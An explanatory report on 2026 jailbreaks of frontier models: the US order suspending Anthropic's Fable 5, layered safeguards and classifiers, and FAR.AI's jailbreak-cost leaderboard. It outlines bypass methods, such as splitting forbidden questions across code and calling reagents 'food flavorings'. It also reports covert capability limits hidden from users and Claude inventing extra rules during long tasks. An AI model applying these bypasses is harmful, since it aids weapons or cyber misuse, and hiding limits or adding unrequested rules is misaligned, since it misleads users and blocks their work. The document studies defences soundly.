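# Preventing jailbreaks of frontier AI models, and ordering a model withdrawn when one is found

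## What a jailbreak is, and the US order of June 2026

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. It can be a single oddly worded question or a long script that took weeks to develop. Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, because a model that can help maintainers find security holes in their software can also help attackers find them.

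Can developers prevent jailbreaks, or only make them rare and difficult to find? If some will always get through, what must a government show and do to withdraw a model from the market because of one? The second question was hypothetical until 12 June 2026. That day, after a report of one jailbreak, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

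### Hosted models and safeguards

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are hosted, meaning that they run on the servers of their developer or a cloud provider. Users send requests over the network and receive answers, but they never receive the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it without the developer. Anthropic served Fable 5 from its own platforms, and Amazon's cloud business also offered it, as AWS (2026) announced on launch day.

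When a company hosts a model, every request passes through machines that it or its cloud partners control. The company can check requests and responses, keep records of what people ask, change the checks overnight without anybody installing anything, and turn the model off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies, and a government letter to the developer would achieve very little.

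Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse of a model. The developer trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Around the model, the developer adds safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they rate as harmful), monitoring for patterns of abuse, account bans, and limits on who gets access. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice saying so. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that some of the requests they caught would be harmless.

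A jailbreak is possible because the blocked ability is still in the model's weights. The user has to get past the safeguards but doesn't have to teach the model anything.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Suppose a school runs a hosted model as a homework tutor, with safeguards that allow hints but never finished answers. A pupil types in a long-division problem with a wrong answer and asks the tutor to mark it, and the tutor gives the right answer in its correction. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. It works on sums but won't produce an essay on *Macbeth*. Now suppose a second pupil finds a paragraph of text that, when pasted in front of any request, makes the tutor write the essay, French translation or geometry proof. This is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole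 class of blocked behaviours.

The first pupil's request was ordinary, since marking is part of a tutor's job. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the June order also looked ordinary, because it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

The line between universal and narrow jailbreaks is vague. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defined a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly bypass" the safeguards and open up a wide range of cyber capabilities. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined it as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Neither definition gives a number of tasks or a threshold, so a technique that worked for six kinds of attack out of twenty could get either label. This matters because Anthropic, an interested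 party, based much of its case on the June jailbreak being narrow.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both descend from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a restricted group of companies and institutions in April 2026. Anthropic warned that the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities made it too risky to distribute more widely. Its invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, was meant for firms that would use the model to find and repair vulnerabilities in important software. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

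On 9 June Anthropic released both successors, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners, starting with the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the relationship between the two models the same way on the day of the release.

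Anthropic said it lifted the safeguards on Mythos 5 "in some areas", so AWS's description of it as the same model "without those safety classifiers" is slightly too simple. Glasswing partners got the model with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic also planned to give a few biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. The launch post calls the researchers' version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another, which suggests that the names refer to sets of safeguards more than to separate products.

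Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions performance was effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. The two models differ only when a classifier intervenes. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give any paying customer the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. A narrow one would give them only a small part of those capabilities, or possibly nothing they couldn't get from another model.

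### From release to restoration

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on the market, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy, and their account appears in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an is-informed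 letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a given export, with immediate effect. The law firm considers it unprecedented to extend such controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

Lutnick's letter barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but it applied to them wherever they were, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

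Sources disagree slightly about when this happened. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the suspension a day after the directive. But Anthropic announced it in a statement dated 12 June, and Fortune (2026), in a report time-stamped 12:25 am Eastern, placed the shutdown "late on Friday", so 12 June is right for Washington. (Chatham House is in London, where it may already have been Saturday.)

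Talks began almost immediately. Anthropic's representatives held virtual meetings with officials, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, later met Lutnick. Lutnick had addressed the first letter to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Wingrove and Metz's sources said Amodei took a hands-off role and that this helped reduce friction.

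The government's position, according to Gold's CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), was that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic held that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had turned up only minor flaws which other public models could also find, and that this was no reason to recall a commercial product.

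The first concession came two weeks after the order. In a letter of Friday 26 June, this time to Brown, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter announced no change to the restrictions on Fable 5, which stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its earlier return makes sense given the number of users. The government could approve a short list of American organisations by name, whereas anybody with an account could use Fable 5, and the worry was about what an unknown user might get out of it.

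On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique and made several promises to the government. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it back soon after. The public had been without it between eighteen and nineteen days, about six times as long as it had been on sale.

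### Lifted, or partially reversed?

Accounts differ on whether the restriction was lifted in full. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the export controls on both models "have been lifted". In a July report on a congressional hearing about the affair, S&P Global wrote that the agency "partially reversed the restriction" after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations.

Anthropic is right about the legal position of both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick stated in a letter, which Reuters saw, that the controls were withdrawn. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the passage, under which a licence is "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the Mythos or Fable models. The same sentence also covers deemed exports, meaning the release of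 controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The wording applies equally to both models. Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian article drawing on a Reuters report, adds that Lutnick kept the right to reassess if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. The department may therefore impose controls again, but for now they are lifted.

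"Partially reversed" fits the step of 26 June, which Reuters described in almost the same words. But S&P Global's period of two and a half weeks, counted from 12 June, ends at about 30 June, when the reversal was formally complete. "Partially reversed" is easier to defend as a description of who could actually use Mythos 5.

| Period (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
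| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | The general public, worldwide | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations approved by the government, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

For Fable 5, then, "lifted" is accurate in law and in practice, though the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

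It is less clear who regained access to Mythos 5. CIO Dive reported that it came back for a coalition of trusted partners, as before the ban, and Bove wrote that both models were available again to their respective users. Anthropic's own post of 30 June describes a narrower restoration, to "a set of US organizations" under the approval of 26 June, and says the company was still coordinating with the government about the wider circle of Glasswing partners, American and foreign. An update of 1 July says that access to both models "is now restored", but not for whom. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported that Australian agencies had regained Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

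The licence requirement for Mythos 5 had therefore ended completely, but access was only partly restored at the start of July. An informal arrangement between Anthropic and the government seems to have kept the remaining partners waiting. An arrangement of this kind existed before the order, since Anthropic had said at launch that it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government.

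## How developers try to stop jailbreaks

Anthropic uses several safeguards to keep Fable 5's customers away from the abilities it reserves for vetted users of Mythos 5, because it doesn't trust any single one to be enough. It calls this defence in depth, a term from security engineering for stacking imperfect defences so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest.

### One request, layer by layer

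Suppose a stranger pastes the source code of a mail server into Fable 5 and asks for a program that breaks into it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one obstacle to jailbreaks. Anthropic says its safeguards staff work with its fine-tuning teams, for example by updating the reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Refusal training works best on blunt requests. It works less well when a user claims a legitimate role, such as maintaining the mail server they are asking about, because the model can judge the claim only from the conversation, which the user partly writes.

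A safety classifier also reads the request and can catch familiar jailbreak wording that might work on the main model, but an attacker can split a request into pieces that look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes attackers who scattered the words of a forbidden question across several code functions and then told the model to put them back together.

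The classifier therefore also checks the answer as the model writes it, a few words at a time and together with the question, and can cut the answer off partway. This catches many split-up requests, since the pieces usually have to come together somewhere in the answer. It is much less effective when both the question and the answer look like ordinary work. Anthropic described the June jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which is hard for any filter of this kind to classify.

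When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, and by August flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 has less biological skill and so can give a malicious user less help. Fallback mostly benefits people whose requests were flagged by mistake, because they still get a decent answer. It has no effect on harmful requests that the classifiers miss.

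Those requests may still turn up in the logs. Since June, Claude has produced a short hidden assessment after its answers, noting whether the conversation looked harmful and how urgently someone should review it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments on Fable 5 picked up 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the figures leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. The assessments also don't block anything, since Claude produces them after the user has the answer.

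A developer can close the account of someone who jailbreaks its model. But the technique still works for everyone else, and the banned customer may come back under another name. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillation operations often use thousands of fake accounts.

Layers of defence also fail when they are switched off. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company still had the transcripts, so it could run another model over every human message. That model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use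 (useful for both good and harm).

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are based on a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. Anthropic generates synthetic training examples from these rules and fine-tunes a small language model on them to tell the two kinds of content apart. The classifier scores each exchange and blocks those that reach a threshold its builders choose. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot sessions.

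Written rules make the filter fairly easy to revise. In August, to let more biology questions through, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out which benign uses are allowed. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

The first version, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The answer classifier also judged each answer without the question. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look like it was about cooking.

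Jailbreaks that split up a request and disguise the answer make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap between the two attacks than reassured by the drop, because the gap suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce performance less.

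One of the three changes in the January 2026 version was to replace the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. The classifier removed much of the blind spot but cost 50% more to run than the older design.

The researchers then added a first filter that uses little compute. It reads everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a second filter that uses more. The first filter can flag text on weak evidence, because a false alarm leads only to a second check, not a refusal. In their first trial of this arrangement, about 10% of traffic went on to the second filter, and total compute fell to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

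The third change made the cheap filter almost free. As a language model works out its next word, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant, while σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. By the paper's estimate, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, takes about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while even a small separate filter takes some 8 billion.

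Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange midway through. Two conversations may open with the same innocent paragraph before one turns to nerve agents, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The researchers weighted the training towards the points where the probe gave the highest scores for harm, and averaged its scores over 16 word fragments so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. When the finished system passes an exchange on to the more compute-intensive classifier, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

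The paper compares four designs. Below, I call a jailbreak serious if it meets the paper's test, which is getting the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused |
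|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and expensive filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction, but that is relative to its own exchange classifier. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about twenty-nine-fold, which is still enough to make a noticeable overhead minor.

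The new architecture explains little of the fall in false positives. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%. The finished system also refused slightly more traffic than the version without probes.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. That is encouraging, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and each find were independent, a split at least as lopsided as one jailbreak against the older design's thirteen would still occur about one time in seven.

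The paper also reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. But it takes its definition of "universal" from the 2025 work, which required success on only a majority of the questions. The one serious jailbreak succeeded on six, so it arguably qualifies. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort.

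### The safety margin

All of those tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, which few people ask a chatbot about for innocent reasons. Cybersecurity is harder to restrict because programmers deal with security flaws in their normal work.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities) as harmful. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, as well as some that are probably benign, as a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near whatever line they enforce, so Anthropic draws the line well within the range of harmless requests, where most mistakes will inconvenience users without helping attackers.

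Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities without waiting for a more precise filter. It went further in biology and blocked almost everything. Anthropic says that waiting for a better filter would have delayed users' access by weeks or months, and that biology is especially hard to divide into safe and dangerous work. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

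The margin also means that someone who slips only slightly past the classifier gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic judged every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind, including the one that prompted the government's order.

Getting past a block counts as a jailbreak even when the answer is harmless, so the more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more harmless jailbreaks there are to find. A cautious developer may therefore receive more jailbreak reports than a careless one. It is hard to tell how dangerous a jailbreak is without knowing what the model produced.

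The line can also move. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it allowed the public model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in the report that led to the June order. (In one case they also got code demonstrating an exploit, which the new rules would still block.)

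### What users pay for it

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters affected under 5% of sessions on average at launch. The rate would have varied widely between users, from hardly ever for somebody planning a holiday to constantly for a biologist.

Complaints began on the first day. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had announced the previous month that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In September, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

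The angriest complaints concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic had made Fable 5 give weaker help with building frontier language models, without switching to another model or telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, however frustrating, but objected to a model that became less intelligent without notice.

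Hidden limits keep jailbreakers from learning at once that an attempt has failed, as they would from a visible notice. But they also leave honest users unable to trust any answer in the affected field. Anthropic apologised and announced on 10 June that it would make the limits visible. Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported in late November that users still accused Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects. An Anthropic executive denied that the company had trained it to do so, and blamed part of the trouble on Claude inventing extra rules for itself during long tasks and then sticking to them.

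Anthropic has since narrowed the visible filters several times. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

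These counts all come from Anthropic, as does the claim that the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as before. Part of September's reduction in blocks came from a rule change that allowed vulnerability searches, rather than from a better classifier.

### Measures outside the model

An attacker can split a harmful task across many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation reveals it. To help detect this, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days with Fable 5. The rule made no noticeable difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations that had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing.

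Many of those organisations, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to work with. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns over time and send any warnings to the customer's staff. This should work well if someone has stolen a bank's login details. It looks weaker when the customer is misusing the model, since the warning goes to that same customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, which by Anthropic's own reasoning leaves a gap in detection.

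Bug bounties invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A bounty helps only if the finder prefers reporting a jailbreak to using it, and if the developer can act quickly on the report.

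Vetted access lets a developer take into account who is asking, which no classifier can determine from the request alone. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, may type exactly the same request as a criminal. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and, in partnership with the US government, a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2 among the models open to approved security teams. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can still use the model through Claude Security, a product that limits them to scanning code and tracking whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

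Vetting can also fail, because people can lie or lose their passwords. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious actor could probably have got around vetting before April 2026 by taking a red-teaming job with one of its contractors.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI uses a similar combination of safeguards. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published two weeks after the order against Anthropic, describes a model trained to refuse prohibited cybersecurity help, classifiers that check the model's output as it appears, reviews of suspicious accounts, and different levels of access for different users.

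The main difference is what happens after an alarm. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI may pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If the reviewer finds the output acceptable, the user gets Sol's own answer after a short delay. If not, OpenAI withholds it. An innocent user of Fable 5 who trips the final classifier gets a quick answer from a weaker model. That user would be better off under OpenAI's method if the reviewer correctly approved the answer, but worse off if it wrongly rejected it.

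Both companies put a filter that uses little compute before one that uses much more, but they have designed the first filter differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first filter in OpenAI's earlier systems checked only whether a conversation touched on a dangerous subject such as biology, whereas theirs looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in Nvidia A100 chips) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of its own safeguards, alongside human red-teaming. It adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its regular tests. The number of GPU hours doesn't measure how well the safeguards held. OpenAI warns in its announcement that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but it doesn't estimate how often, so the rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 5% of sessions.

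At the government's request, OpenAI first released Sol only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said this shouldn't become the normal way to launch a model, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

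## How the safeguards perform when tested

Much of the evidence on how well safeguards work comes from the companies that built them. An independent check requires someone who doesn't sell the model to attack the finished product and record the results.

### What a tester can measure

The simplest result is a success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to produce blocked material. It is easy to misread, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

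1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, a person who gives up after five attempts gets through about 5% of the time. A script that makes 300 attempts gets through about 95% of the time and, at ten cents an attempt, costs $30. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and the developer may close the account long before the 300th attempt. Even so, a model with a 1% jailbreak success rate could be safe or badly exposed, depending on who is attacking it and how much they can spend.

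Some testers therefore measure the hours or dollars it takes to find a technique that works reliably. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, though the result depends heavily on the tester's skill and tools. They also run the technique unchanged on many different requests to measure how broadly it works, which distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a narrow one.

A jailbreak is also less useful to an attacker if it makes the model worse at the task. Jailbreaking lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores, for example. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that this loss in performance shrinks as models become more capable and nearly vanishes with the most advanced jailbreaks.

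### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the safeguards of four companies by running the same attacks against a flagship model from each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are openly malicious, and the other half are technical and state no purpose. Outside experts checked that the technical requests had little or no legitimate use.

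The team then built candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, to imitate an attacker with the toolkit but no particular skill, and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken over two million prompts, so FAR.AI eliminated candidates in rounds. To survive in a given area, a candidate had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24 new ones, and finally 54 (75%) of the full 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it passed the last round in at least one area. This process loses few effective candidates, because a technique that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

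| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The success of a jailbreak depends partly on the attacker's expertise. About 6% of the random candidates worked against Grok, compared with 77% of those the expert chose, even though the expert hadn't tailored the choices to any one model. Someone with that much experience could expect to succeed on the first or second try.

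### How far to trust the dollar figures

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. That implies it spent roughly $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Such an average makes a model look very cheap to break if most of the jailbreaks are slight variations on one idea.

An appendix to the report has a second estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. In outline, it multiplies three quantities:

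cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one succeeds × attempts per candidate

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. These figures exclude biology, where the random search found none. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening and tested every candidate in full would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. Many individuals could still afford these sums, and the ranking of the models stays the same. But FAR.AI's headline figure for both models, "under $300", is near the bottom of its own range.

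The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates one result, claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. According to the technical report, neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one area. The announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area at $24, but the more careful estimate is $206.

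The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and Sol is a minimum, not a measured price. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would. FAR.AI converted that limit into a price. It gives the same minimum for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost for Fable 5 could be $20,000 or $2 million, and the "over a hundredfold" spread between models compares a measured price with a minimum.

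### What a score of zero leaves open

FAR.AI used another AI model to grade the answers and had its staff check 600 of them by hand. The grader rarely raised false alarms (2.3%) but missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge these errors but argue that they don't affect the comparison between models.

The grader's misses could matter more in biology than the paper allows, because the grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks there. If it missed a third of every technique's successes, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, some of the safeguards' apparent strength in biology may come from the grader's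 misses. Nobody knows how much the grader missed for Fable 5 and Sol, because the hand-checked answers from Anthropic and OpenAI came from older models, and the checkers found no real jailbreaks among them to test the grader on.

Under this threshold, a technique that got answers to half the dangerous requests in an area would not count as a jailbreak. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

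FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which respond to what the target does, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the results probably overstate the robustness of Fable 5 and Sol more than that of the other two models.

The leaderboard is even less informative about the jailbreak behind the June order. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added a classifier against that technique. FAR.AI also chose requests that were hard to pass off as legitimate work, so its tests would probably have missed a narrow jailbreak made of ordinary programming tasks, which is how Anthropic described the June one. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it had tested two weeks earlier.

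On 24 July 2026, about a week after FAR.AI's last round of testing, someone claimed to have found a universal jailbreak. None of the test results discussed here verifies the claim, because FAR.AI and the two government bodies below had finished the relevant testing by then. Verifying it would require someone else to run the technique unchanged on dozens of new requests and check the answers. Until that happens, the claim is weak evidence about any model.

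### A minimum standard, and newer models

FAR.AI published the results with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers would use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection works reliably in the five areas. The argument for the standard is that several companies already run defences that stop these attacks, and descriptions of the defences are public, so a company whose model fails has no technical excuse.

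FAR.AI recommends meeting the standard with several layers of safeguards, including independent filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's hidden reasoning, and probes on its internal activations like the ones Anthropic uses. It also suggests that governments could buy only models that meet the standard.

Passing would be a weak guarantee, as FAR.AI itself says. The set of attacks is fixed until the next revision, and FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could improve their defences, so a company could patch the listed attacks and little else. I would still read a failure as strong evidence of neglect.

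FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but the July results predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The security vendor F5's index of vulnerability to common attacks covers some newer models. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third, above Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. F5's scores can't be converted into FAR.AI's costs, and the two rankings may differ because the tests do. SpaceXAI may also have improved its safeguards since July, so Grok 4.5's result is a poor guide to Grok today.

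### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Its staff posed as ordinary customers and tried to get help with planning an attack. The GAO published the results on 18 November.

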